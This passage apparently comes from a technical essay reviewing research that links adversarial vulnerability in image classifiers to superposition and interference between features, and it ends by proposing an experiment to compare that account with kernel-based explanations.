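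*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability in small artificial networks rose with the number of concepts per dimension, but drew only tentative conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. Their toy networks compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the inputs sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they compared, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust one.

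Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody has a method for changing the amount of superposition in such networks. They used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training, and fitted sparse autoencoders, models that reconstruct a network's activations from a few of many learned directions. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which they interpret as less superposition. Adversarial training could also simplify the activations in some other way, although they say they know of no plausible alternative. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder directions as clean images in the last stage of the network. For FGSM the ratio was only 1.02, so not every attack sharply increases the number of active directions at that stage.

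Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make more precise predictions. In a linear network with a narrow middle layer, they calculate the best perturbation from the directions of the classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, so that each network arranged its classes differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement.

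Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, they correlated each attack's effect on the classes not involved in it with the effect that interference predicts. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without the extra layer, strong weight decay, which compresses the representation, raised the correlation to 0.79. Interference between class directions therefore explains the attacks well in heavily compressed networks but poorly in a network with room for all its classes. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

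This account conflicts more with the second premise than with the first. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that determine the class, and brittle in a network that doesn't. Brittleness would then depend on the representation as well as the image. Kernel features are compatible with this, since they also depend on the architecture.

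Tsilivis and Kempe's wide networks are evidence that adversarial examples do not require superposition. The networks' robust accuracy fell to 0%, even though they had up to 10,000 hidden units to separate two classes of images with 3,072 pixel values each. Training also cannot have compressed the representation much, because the weights hardly move in the fixed-kernel regime.

For networks that do use superposition, the two accounts can be compared in the toy models, where the true concepts are known. One could calculate a toy model's empirical kernel, check whether its leading eigenvectors match the concepts, and attack each kernel feature separately. If interference causes adversarial examples, the features whose concepts overlap least with the others should be the most robust, even among features with similar eigenvalues.
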